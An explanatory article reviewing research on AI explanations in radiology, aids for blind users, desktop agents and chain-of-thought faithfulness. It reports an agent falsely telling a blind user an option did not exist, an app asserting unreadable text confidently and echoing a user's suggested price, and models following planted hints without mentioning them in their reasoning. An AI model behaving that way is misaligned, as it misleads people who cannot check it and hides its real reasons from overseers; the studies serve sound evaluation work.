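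Explanation quality affected participants less with text than with maps. In the confusing cases, where the advice was right but the explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text because they accepted the advice more often. But this also makes text a weak warning, because people who accept right advice despite a poor explanation may accept wrong advice despite one too. Participants didn't spend longer on cases with poor explanations, so there is no sign that these made them look more closely.

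A clinician can't know which of the four types they are looking at without already knowing whether the advice is right, so the value of explanations in a hospital would depend on how common each type is. The experiment can't measure that, because the researchers chose cases to give an even spread of explanation quality. The radiologists did rate explanations of wrong advice much lower on average, which suggests that matching cases would be more common. But they had already decided the advice was wrong when they gave those ratings, which may have influenced them.

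Participants still gave text the best average rank (1.85 out of 4), followed by the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and maps (3.11). They estimated that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. They took about 43 seconds per X-ray with either text or the combination, compared with 36 seconds with no explanation, so time doesn't explain why they preferred text to the combination.

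### Radiologists and chains of thought

The more encouraging result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic*, accuracy in radiology. They recruited 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, giving 2,020 assessments. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

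- **Standard output.** GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- **Differential diagnosis.** GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each.
- **Chain of thought.** GPT-4 reasoned step by step towards a single diagnosis, in about 190 words.

Radiologists who received the chain of thought were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the standard output. The 7.2-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Neither the standard output nor the differential diagnosis significantly improved accuracy over working without AI.

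GPT-4 received the scans as well as the patient descriptions, but it may not have relied on the scans. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* that some medical models can answer many questions without using the image.

The next table shows how often GPT-4 was right and how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. A range means the figure depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the differential diagnosis, the table counts only the first diagnosis on the list.

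| Output | GPT-4 right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, seeing the AI's chain of thought seems to have made radiologists more willing to follow its correct diagnoses. Mishra and colleagues found much the same with explanations of used-car advice. Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. That is plausible in comparison with a list of five diagnoses, because radiologists followed the list when its first entry was wrong far more often than they followed a wrong diagnosis presented with a chain of thought. But radiologists who received the standard output followed wrong diagnoses no more often than those who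 received the chain of thought.

The radiologists don't seem to have judged a diagnosis by the quality of its chain of thought either. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the chain of thought was correct and 94% of the time if it wasn't.

Part of the 7.2-point advantage comes from GPT-4 getting one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote a chain of thought. One case is 5 percentage points, so if radiologists follow a correct diagnosis about 90% of the time, that case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points, depending on how many would have diagnosed it correctly anyway.

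Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of GPT-4 being correct. The chain of thought still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

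GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. Someone who copied every chain-of-thought diagnosis without reading the reasoning would therefore have been more accurate than the average radiologist who read it, but would have caught none of GPT-4's errors.

### How accuracy can rise without better error detection

The two experiments are compatible because, as in the used-car experiment, people can become more accurate just by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, f the share of right advice that people accept, and r the share of wrong advice that they reject. If the task is simply to accept or reject the advice, then

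share of correct decisions = p × f + (1 − p) × r.

Suppose that explanations make people more agreeable, so that they accept 90% of right advice instead of 80%, but reject only 40% of wrong advice instead of 60%. For every 100 cases:

| AI right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations | Wrong advice accepted without explanations | Wrong advice accepted with explanations |
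|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 65 | 20 | 30 |
| 70% | 74 | 75 | 12 | 18 |
| 80% | 76 | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| 90% | 78 | 85 | 4 | 6 |

People behave the same way in every row, and explanations increase the number of errors they accept by half. But a study would report a gain of seven points if the AI is right 90% of the time and a loss of five if it is right half the time. At 70%, the AI's accuracy in the chest X-ray experiment, the average barely changes.

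The real results fit this pattern. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, the 7.3-point disadvantage of text on wrong advice applied to only 30% of cases, so it lowered overall accuracy by about 2.2 points. A gain of about 3 points on right advice would offset that loss. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, the chain of thought was right 80% of the time, so making radiologists more willing to follow right diagnoses was enough to raise the average. Their task was also harder than accepting or rejecting advice, because after rejecting a wrong diagnosis they still had to find the right one.

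Another chest X-ray study shows the same trade-off between two kinds of visual explanation. According to the Radiological Society of North America, physicians saw either local explanations, which highlight part of the image, or global ones, which show similar images from past cases. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with local and 26.1% with global, so they caught slightly fewer errors with local explanations. At these rates, local explanations would still give higher average accuracy for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time.

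The average also counts all mistakes as equally serious. A doctor who rejects a correct reading may order an unnecessary scan, while one who accepts a wrong reading may miss a cancer or treat a disease the patient doesn't have. Which mistake is worse depends on the disease, so a hospital would need to know how often doctors make each one.

### How often medical explanations are wrong

Heart recordings provide some evidence on how often right answers come with flawed explanations. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro images of 928 electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity through several channels called leads. They cropped out any written notes, then asked the models how likely a heart attack was, which leads looked abnormal and what had changed in them.

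GPT-4o was 66% accurate, worse than the 74% it would have scored by never diagnosing a heart attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 30% accurate because it diagnosed a heart attack in nearly every recording. ECG Buddy, a specialized program, was 97% accurate, but at least one of the researchers is affiliated with ARPI, the company that makes it.

An emergency physician and a cardiologist then reviewed a sample of the explanations and agreed on a rating for each:

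| | Fully correct | Partially correct | Completely incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (40 explanations) | 2 | 15 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (37 explanations) | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The clinicians judged 57.5% of GPT-4o's explanations and 54.1% of Gemini's completely incorrect. The researchers deliberately chose roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models' explanations are wrong in general.

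Lee and colleagues report explanation ratings only for right and wrong answers combined. But 20 of GPT-4o's answers in the sample were right and only two of its explanations were fully correct, so at least 18 of the right answers must have come with a flawed explanation. A cardiologist who rejected every answer with a flawed explanation would have rejected nearly all the right ones. By the same reasoning, at least 8 of Gemini's 20 right answers had flawed explanations.

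Both models are now old, and their successors may explain electrocardiograms much better. The study also had experts rate explanations without time pressure, and didn't test whether a busy doctor would notice the faults.

### What persuades a doctor

Better explanations won't necessarily solve the problem. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with AI suggestions. The suggestions came either from GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right 76% of the time, or from GPT-4o, which received the images themselves and was right only 27% of the time.

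When the AI's rationale was of higher quality, readers were less likely to reject right suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if the chance of each error were otherwise 30%, the chance of rejecting a right suggestion would fall to about 25%, and the chance of accepting a wrong one would rise to about 42%.

One patient's chest wall lump was a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, but the AI suggested a different tumor, synovial sarcoma. Its explanation described a well-defined nodule that spanned the pleura and the space between the ribs, and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, the AI correctly identified a fungal infection and explained it well. Three of five readers had been wrong at first, but all five gave the right diagnosis after reading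 the AI's output.

Apparent evidence can have a similar effect with text-only questions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered written dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

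The physicians judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. When they had initially been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians may have read the sources more generously when they already found the AI's answer convincing. Still, the result shows how a citation could lead a physician to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

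Heat maps worked better in a recent mammography study. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations. The researchers had secretly altered 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and in 17.8% with them.

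That is a much larger improvement than in the chest X-ray experiment, but the design may have exaggerated it. The radiologists always read with heat maps last, after reading the same mammograms in two earlier rounds, although the rounds were at least a month apart. The errors were also artificial, created by altering the AI's advice. If the heat maps still reflected the AI's original assessment, they could have conflicted with the altered advice, a conflict that wouldn't occur when an AI makes a mistake of its own.

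Expertise offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In the study by Song and colleagues, readers with more expertise were less likely to accept them (odds ratio 0.54). In the mammography study, without heat maps, the least experienced radiologists followed altered advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. But with heat maps, even the most experienced group made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

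## What if the user cannot see the image?

A clinician who doubts an explanation can look at the scan again, but a blind person asking a phone app about a photo can't check the image, and neither can someone supervising an agent that works from a camera or screen they aren't watching. They have only the answer and the explanation, which the same model wrote from the same reading of the image. If the model misread the image, both texts usually contain the mistake, so they agree with each other and even a careful reader may find nothing wrong.

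He et al. tried to help readers who cannot see the image by having software check it and attach a score to the explanation.

### Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness

The first score, Visual Fidelity, checks claims one at a time, much as FaithScore does:

1. GPT-4o reads the question, answer and explanation, and writes yes-or-no questions about the visual details the explanation mentions. It words each one so that "yes" means the detail is correct.
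2. A verifier, which is also GPT-4o by default, receives the image and these questions, but not the explanation, and answers them.
3. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

The explanation for the clock photo scores 0.50, since the clock is in the image but the midday shadows aren't.

The instructions tell GPT-4o not to write questions about things the explanation describes as absent, so Visual Fidelity wouldn't test a claim such as "there is no mold on the cheese".

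Contrastiveness is meant to detect missing details. Software can't easily know which details matter, so He and colleagues use a substitute. An explanation that contains the decisive detail should support one answer and rule out the others. The steps are:

1. Hide every answer option wherever it appears in the explanation, so that the word itself gives nothing away.
2. Turn the question and each option into a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon."
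3. Have a language model estimate the probability that the explanation implies each statement.
4. Divide the probability for the chosen answer by the total for all options.

For the clock photo, the probabilities are 0.01 for morning, 0.98 for noon and 0.72 for afternoon, while dawn adds almost nothing:

Contrastiveness = 0.98 / (0.01 + 0.98 + 0.72) ≈ 0.57

The explanation supports "afternoon" nearly as well as "noon" because it mentions the clock without giving the time on it. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a much clearer warning than the explanation's simulatability score of 0.98.

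Because Contrastiveness is a ratio, it can be high even when the explanation supports its answer weakly. For example, one explanation of why the white substance on some cupcakes was icing scored only 0.39 for simulatability but 0.996 for Contrastiveness, because it supported the alternatives, butter, mayonnaise and ice cream, even less.

### Do the scores separate right answers from wrong ones?

He and colleagues compared the average scores for right and wrong answers, as they did for simulatability. They used three datasets: A-OKVQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday photos; VizWiz, which has questions that blind people asked about their own phone photos; and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects. The table shows the gap between right and wrong answers, averaged over three VLMs:

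| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Product of the last two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |

The product does best overall, mostly because of its results on A-OKVQA, but it is weak on VizWiz, the dataset closest to what blind people need. Among GPT-4o's answers on VizWiz, right answers scored on average only 0.024 higher than wrong ones for Visual Fidelity, and they scored lower for Contrastiveness (by 0.097) and the product (by 0.082). None of these three differences was statistically significant.

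He and colleagues mainly blame the VizWiz answer key. For one photo of a city, the key accepts "tall buildings" and "skyscrapers" but not GPT-4o's more specific answer, "downtown Toronto". An expert reviewed 20 GPT-4o answers that were marked wrong but had a Visual Fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid.

This is a good reason to distrust the negative numbers, but eight wrong answers still have nearly perfect scores. The key also can't be the only problem, because the Visual Fidelity gap for the same answers rose from 0.024 to 0.104 when He and colleagues replaced the usual verifier, GPT-4o, with the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

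Contrastiveness has another problem on VizWiz. The questions don't come with answer options, so GPT-4o had to invent plausible wrong answers. To do this, it was given the correct answer, which an app on a blind person's phone wouldn't have.

### The user study

He and colleagues then tested whether people could use the scores. Participants saw a question, a VLM's answer and its post-hoc explanation, but not the image. They marked the answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. In each condition, 30 participants per dataset judged ten answers each, for a total of 300 judgments. The answers came from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small, older VLM, and half of them were wrong.

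On A-OKVQA, participants who saw only the explanation were right in 59.1% of the judgments they were sure about. Those who also saw the product of the two scores were right in 70.2%, a gain of 11.1 points. Over-reliance fell by 15.4 points, from 60.7% to 45.3%. The paper defines over-reliance as a fraction of interactions, but its percentages fit the other results only as shares of the wrong answers shown. Converting them on that basis gives these counts for each 300 judgments:

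| Shown with the explanation | Wrong accepted | Wrong rejected | Right accepted | Right rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 44 | 118 | 21 | 26 |
| Random score | 76 | 50 | 104 | 27 | 43 |
| Product of the scores | 68 | 69 | 122 | 13 | 28 |

The random score, which was unrelated to the explanation, still cut over-reliance by ten points, about two-thirds of the reduction with the product. But participants also accepted fewer right answers, and their accuracy hardly changed (59.9%). Seeing any number seems to make people warier, so the drop in over-reliance overstates how informative the product is. The gain in accuracy is better evidence. With the product, participants rejected 25 more wrong answers than with no score and accepted slightly more right ones, though they still accepted 68 of the 150 wrong answers.

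Relabelling the product made little difference to accuracy, which was 70.2% when the product was described as the AI's confidence in the explanation, 67.5% when described as a measure of accurate visual detail, and 68.5% when described as a measure of how well the explanation ruled out other choices. Participants apparently responded more to the number than to its stated meaning.

Presenting Visual Fidelity in words worked at least as well as presenting it as a number. Some participants saw a list of up to two details that the verifier had confirmed and up to two that it hadn't. They were 68.6% accurate on A-OKVQA and 69.1% on VizWiz, compared with 62.9% and 64.7% for participants who saw the numerical score. On VizWiz, participants with no score were 59.4% accurate.

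### What does the explanation itself add?

Everyone in the main study saw an explanation, so it can't show whether people would have done just as well with the answer alone. A supplementary study did have an answer-only stage. Participants judged each answer three times: after seeing the answer, after reading the explanation, and after seeing one or more scores. Pooling the seven groups that judged A-OKVQA answers gives:

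| Stage | Unsure | Right when not unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71% | 59% |
| With explanation | 24% | 61% |
| With explanation and scores | 7% | 63% |

The explanation made people much more willing to decide but barely more accurate when they did. If we include two more groups that judged VizWiz answers, accuracy rose in five groups after the explanation and fell in four.

These figures may understate how much explanations help. People who decide from the answer alone probably do so on the easier questions, so staying 61% accurate across many more questions could be an improvement. But the study paid bonuses only for the final judgment, so participants had little reason to commit before reading everything. A separate group that saw only the answer and had to make a final decision would settle this, but He and colleagues didn't include one.

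The scores also depend on a second model that sees the image. GPT-4o, the verifier, answers 91% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly, compared with LLaVA's 70%. An app with access to GPT-4o could ask it the original question and check whether the two answers match. Even if all of GPT-4o's mistakes fell on questions that LLaVA also got wrong, this comparison would give the right verdict at least 85% of the time on a typical sample with half of LLaVA's answers wrong, compared with the 70.2% that people achieved with the product score.

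LLaVA's own confidence is another alternative, and it needs neither an explanation nor a second model. He and colleagues measured it as the probability LLaVA gave to the first token of its answer. On A-OKVQA, the gap between right and wrong answers was 0.252, not far below the product's 0.320, and confidence matched LLaVA's accuracy more closely than the product did. On the harder MMMU-Pro, both gaps were small (0.055 and 0.090). He and colleagues didn't show participants this confidence figure.

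Explanations might add more when the model that answers is already the best available, because then there is no stronger model to use instead. An explanation breaks a hard question into easier ones, so a weaker verifier that would fail the original question may still be able to tell whether a sign is red. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave GPT-4o's right answers higher Visual Fidelity scores than its wrong ones on both A-OKVQA and VizWiz. The verifier also never reads the explanation as a whole, which should protect it from the preference for informative text that Zou and colleagues found in AI judges. But in the main user study, a strong model checked a weak one.

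The study also did not recruit blind people. Its participants were online workers in the United States with university degrees, judging photos of places they had never been. He and colleagues leave testing with blind and low-vision users to future work. A blind person asking about their own kitchen can't see the photo either, but they can pick up a can, remember what they bought or take another picture.

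### How blind people check an answer

Researchers have mostly used diaries and interviews to study blind users' experiences, and have mostly looked at AI descriptions and answers in general rather than explanations alone. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that used GPT-4o to describe photos and answer follow-up questions. They collected 551 diary entries over two weeks in late 2024.

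Nearly 92% of the one-sentence descriptions contained no invented details, but the follow-up answers were much worse. Of 549 questions answerable from the photo, the app answered 56.6% correctly, and 22.2% of the responses contained false information. When people wanted text read out, 34.6% of the responses contained false information, including wrong cooking times and medicine doses. The app sometimes refused to read sensitive text, but it gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable.

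Participants rated their trust in the information at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed entries. Low ratings often followed a check in the real world. Two participants got wrong answers that would have seemed fine without such a check. One asked whether some cheese had blue mold on it, and the app said it didn't, but a friend nearby could see the mold. The other discovered a misread seat number while boarding a plane.

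Users who cannot see the image can miss errors when nothing else contradicts them. In *Say It My Way*, a 2026 study of 11 blind people using the app Be My AI, one participant asked for the expiration date on a bag of salad and was told February 2024. She knew it couldn't be that old. But a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found the same pattern. Participants could check answers most easily when they already knew something about the subject, but they often turned to AI because they didn't.

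People have developed ways to get independent evidence. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people who described several:

- One scans a can's barcode, then checks whether the AI's description matches.
- One takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the answer if it keeps coming back the same.
- One gives up on the AI for money or important documents if it behaves oddly, and calls a human volunteer.

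The barcode and the volunteer are sources of information separate from the AI, and new photos give the model another chance to answer correctly, though it may repeat the same mistake. None of these methods depends on reading the AI's reasons more carefully.

### Why people want to ask follow-up questions

Participants in the interviews by Sakib and colleagues preferred a back-and-forth conversation to a fixed explanation, partly because it was more efficient. A long description of the whole scene makes it harder to find the one item the person asked about, and a screen reader has to read it out in order. People in the diary study had similar motives for asking questions. They wanted details the description had left out, the exact wording of a label, or confirmation that something was present. They asked questions in 68% of entries, although the researchers had deliberately kept the first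 descriptions short to encourage questions.

The other reason was to challenge the answer. One interviewee liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and hear that, on a closer look, it was maroon. But a changed answer doesn't prove that the app checked the image again. In *Say It My Way*, an app told a participant that a dog bed cost $699.90, and the participant asked whether the price was actually $69.99. The app then gave the corrected price, but nobody could tell whether it had reread the tag or only repeated the participant's figure. A safer test would be to ask for the price again in a new conversation, without suggesting a figure.

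Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated this kind of repeated questioning. They asked three VLMs to describe each image three times, then had software summarize where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed. Fifteen blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of difficult images:

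| What participants received | Unreliable claims reported per image | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| All nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Summary of differences | 2.62 | 3.93 |

When participants had only one description, they judged it by how detailed and confident it sounded. One participant thought a description of a chart was very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", but descriptions of that chart were among those with the most factual errors. When participants had several descriptions, they looked for disagreements between them instead.

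Nine descriptions also contain more errors than one, so the counts don't measure skill alone. Still, the extra suspicion was mostly justified. Of the 118 claims that participants reported with the summary, the researchers judged 91 to be incorrect or impossible to verify from the image, and only 13 to be false alarms. The method can't reveal a mistake that all the models make, and it can cast doubt on a true detail that only one model mentions.

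*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes an earlier system, ImageExplorer, that let blind people explore an image by touch in several layers. They were more skeptical of AI errors when they explored images this way than when they read captions.

### Why people blame themselves

The people Sakib and colleagues interviewed often blamed their own photography when an answer was wrong or unhelpful. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one said, listing bad lighting and the wrong distance as possible causes. The researchers call this a self-blame bias and argue that it protects the model from scrutiny, since someone who thinks they took a bad photo won't conclude that the model invents things.

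Six interviews can't show how common this is, and the users are sometimes right. In the Be My AI study, taking more photos solved about two-thirds of the cases where the needed information was missing or unreadable. But a bad photo and a misreading of a good photo can produce the same wrong answer. A sighted user can look at the photo to see which happened, while a blind user needs the app to report that the label is blurred or out of frame before it offers a guess.

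### Supervising an agent

Checking gets harder when the AI acts instead of just answering. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied eight blind people using an agent that operated their desktop applications for them. Over three weeks they gave it 1,258 commands, and the agent, which ran on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of them. Another third ended partway, on average after about two-thirds of the required steps. For example, when asked to save a document as a PDF, the agent opened the right menu and chose the format but never pressed the final "Save" button.

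A sighted person watching the screen would notice that. Blind users could review the agent's actions through a screen reader, but this takes time, and the methods they use to check photos don't transfer well. Sakib and colleagues point out that users can't check a scheduling decision by photographing it from three angles, and that calling a volunteer is too late once the agent has sent the message.

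Participants therefore wanted the agent to explain its plan before acting, ask about anything unclear, and get permission before steps that are hard to undo. This would let them stop a plan they disagreed with, but it wouldn't protect them from a false report about the screen. In one case, the agent told a user that Word had no option for custom margins, when the option was in a menu it had failed to find.

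## Do the stated reasons show what the model relied on?

Checking every visual detail in an explanation doesn't show whether those details led to the answer. To find out, researchers alter something in the input that the explanation cites, or add a hint that the explanation ought to mention, and see whether the model's answer changes.

Researchers can alter a detail that the explanation cites to check whether the answer depended on it. They can also add a hint to the input and, if it changes the answer, check whether the explanation mentions it. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other, and passing both doesn't prove that it is complete, because researchers can only test influences they have thought of.

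### Editing the cited evidence

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated the editing test. It works as follows:

1. The VLM answers a question about a photo. A follow-up message asks for the reason, based on the most important visual feature.
2. A language model picks out the feature that the explanation presents as decisive and writes an instruction for changing it.
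3. An image editor makes the change, ideally leaving everything else alone.
4. The VLM answers the same question about the edited photo and explains its new answer.
5. A language model judges whether the new answer fits the edit and whether the new explanation reflects it.

Each judgment is 1 or 0, and the consistency score for a feature is their product:

consistency = (answer fits the edit) × (explanation reflects the edit)

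An explanation that cites several features gets the average of their scores, though Ding and colleagues tested only one feature per explanation.

In one case, a VLM identified a sport as rugby and gave the oval ball as the most important clue. The editing instruction was to replace the ball with a round soccer ball. The VLM still answered "rugby" and explained that the ball in the image was oval. The score was 0.

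Ding and colleagues ran the test on 120 questions from OK-VQA, a dataset of questions about photos that require outside knowledge:

| Model | Answer fits | Explanation fits | Both (consistency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

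Even the best model failed about a third of the tests. Its lead over the others is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the features and judged the results. When Qwen3-235B did both instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555, about the same as two of the open models had scored under the original judge.

A pass is also limited evidence that a VLM relied on its stated reason. In another case, a VLM called a cat a domestic shorthair and gave its coat as the reason. After the editor gave the cat Siamese markings, the VLM called it Siamese and scored 1. This shows that the coat can change the answer, but any model that recognizes Siamese cats would probably have changed its answer, whatever it had relied on the first time.

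### Why a faithful explanation can fail

Suppose a model answers "no" to "Can the bus go?" whenever it detects a red light or a line of stopped cars, and the photo shows both. An explanation that cites only the light is accurate but incomplete. If researchers edit the photo to turn the light green, the model still answers "no" because of the stopped cars, so the explanation fails the test. To detect this redundancy, they would have to edit the light and the cars separately and then together.

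Redundancy may explain why the model kept answering "rugby", since the players or the field could have been enough to identify the sport, but it doesn't explain why the second explanation still described an oval ball. Either the model filled in the shape typical of a rugby ball, or the edit failed. The judge's instructions include the answers, the explanations and the editing instruction, but neither image, so the judge can't tell which happened.

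A study of chest X-rays shows how much redundancy and the edit itself can matter. Lotfinia and colleagues took 452 X-rays on which radiologists had marked the area showing a disease, and asked models whether the disease was present. They then blacked out the marked area, or an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed:

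| System | Marked area hidden | Other area hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

The image-only classifier had no input except the X-ray, yet hiding the marked area changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It must usually have found enough evidence elsewhere in the image. Some X-rays had a second marked area that stayed visible, but even when there was only one, hiding it changed only 7.4% of correct answers. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that a system ignored what was removed.

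The last column shows the opposite problem, that covering a supposedly irrelevant area also changed answers. For Qwen3-VL-32B, it changed nearly as many as covering the disease did. Without that comparison, someone could have attributed most of the 17.5% to the diseased area. Ding and colleagues made no such comparison, though they could have had the editor change an object that the explanation didn't cite, to see how often answers change after any edit. They do suggest confining edits to a marked region and measuring how similar the two images are.

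### Planting a hint

Researchers can plant a hint in the prompt and check whether it appears in the model's explanation. Turpin and colleagues tested text-only language models this way in 2023 and found that a suggested answer could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the test to images, using 100 questions about which of two objects, each in a colored box, was closer to the camera. The textual cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint written on the image, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions.

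The cue favored the right answer in one version of each question and the wrong answer in the other. If a model got only the first version right, the cue had probably changed its answer. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the chain of thought gave the cue as a reason.

Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, often mentioned the cue, while the other models almost never did. But even the reinforcement-trained models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever mentioned box thickness or position. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention cues that seem reasonable to use, as a hint does and a thick outline doesn't.

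They found a similar contrast with cues that nobody had planted. When classifying birds as water birds or land birds, the 12 models often relied on the background, and gave it as a reason in 41% to 94% of the relevant cases. When classifying celebrities' hair as blond or not, they almost never gave gender as a reason, although blond hair was more common among the women in the dataset. However, gender also had less influence to report. The background changed the models' accuracy by 7 to 64 percentage points, while gender changed it by at most 10, and in the opposite direction for one model.

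Some of the chains of thought contradicted themselves without mentioning the cue. One described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader could catch that contradiction without knowing about any cue. Such contradictions were less common with visual cues, which models also mentioned least.

### More disclosure with more errors

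A model can mention a hint more often without being better at resisting it, as Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What They Say*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colors of polygons in computer-generated scenes and kept the 50 scenes for which it answered correctly without hints. In one condition, they added marks to the image that suggested a wrong answer. In another, they also added a written hint for the same wrong answer.

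They recorded whether the model chose the hinted answer and whether its chain of thought mentioned a hint, which they call cue acknowledgment:

| What the model did | Visual hint only | Visual and written hints |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a hint and mentioned one | 4 | 43 |
| Followed a hint and mentioned none | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and mentioned a hint | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted and mentioned none | 3 | 1 |
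| Total | 50 | 50 |

Hint-following errors rose from 44 (88%) to 49 (98%). Errors that mentioned no hint fell from 40 (80%) to 6 (12%). These silent errors can become rarer in two ways, because

silent errors = all hint-following errors × share of them that mention no hint.

With the visual hint alone, that is 88% × 40/44 = 80%. With both hints, it is 98% × 6/49 = 12%. The first factor got slightly worse, but the second fell so much that the product looks like a big improvement. The written hint also pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and it gave the model something easy to mention.

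Even the new mentions were incomplete. Of the 49 errors with both hints, the explanation mentioned only the written hint in 35, only the visual hint in three, both in five and neither in six. Yet the visual hint had produced 44 errors on its own. A reader could learn about the written hint without suspecting that the marks were also a hint. The researchers can't tell whether the model failed to recognize the marks as a hint or just left them out of its explanation.

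The extra disclosure could still help an auditor. Someone who rejected every answer that mentioned a hint would catch 43 of the 49 errors made when the model was given both hints, compared with 4 of 44 when it was given only the visual hint. But every hint in this comparison was misleading. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave the model helpful hints of both kinds on the full set of 100 scenes, it got 96 right, compared with 50 without hints. If the model mentions helpful hints too, this auditor would also reject many right answers. It would be better to treat a mention as a reason to check the answer another way.

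When given both hints, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, mentioned at least one in all 48 of its scenes and followed them in exactly half, so a reader could not tell from a mention whether it had resisted the hints.

Asking models to disclose more didn't reliably reduce errors. When the prompt told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its visual evidence first and mention any cues, silent errors fell from 6 to 0 in 40 matched scenes, but total errors stayed at 39. With recolored photographs, the same prompt raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%. Across 12 comparisons covering different models and tasks, errors rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

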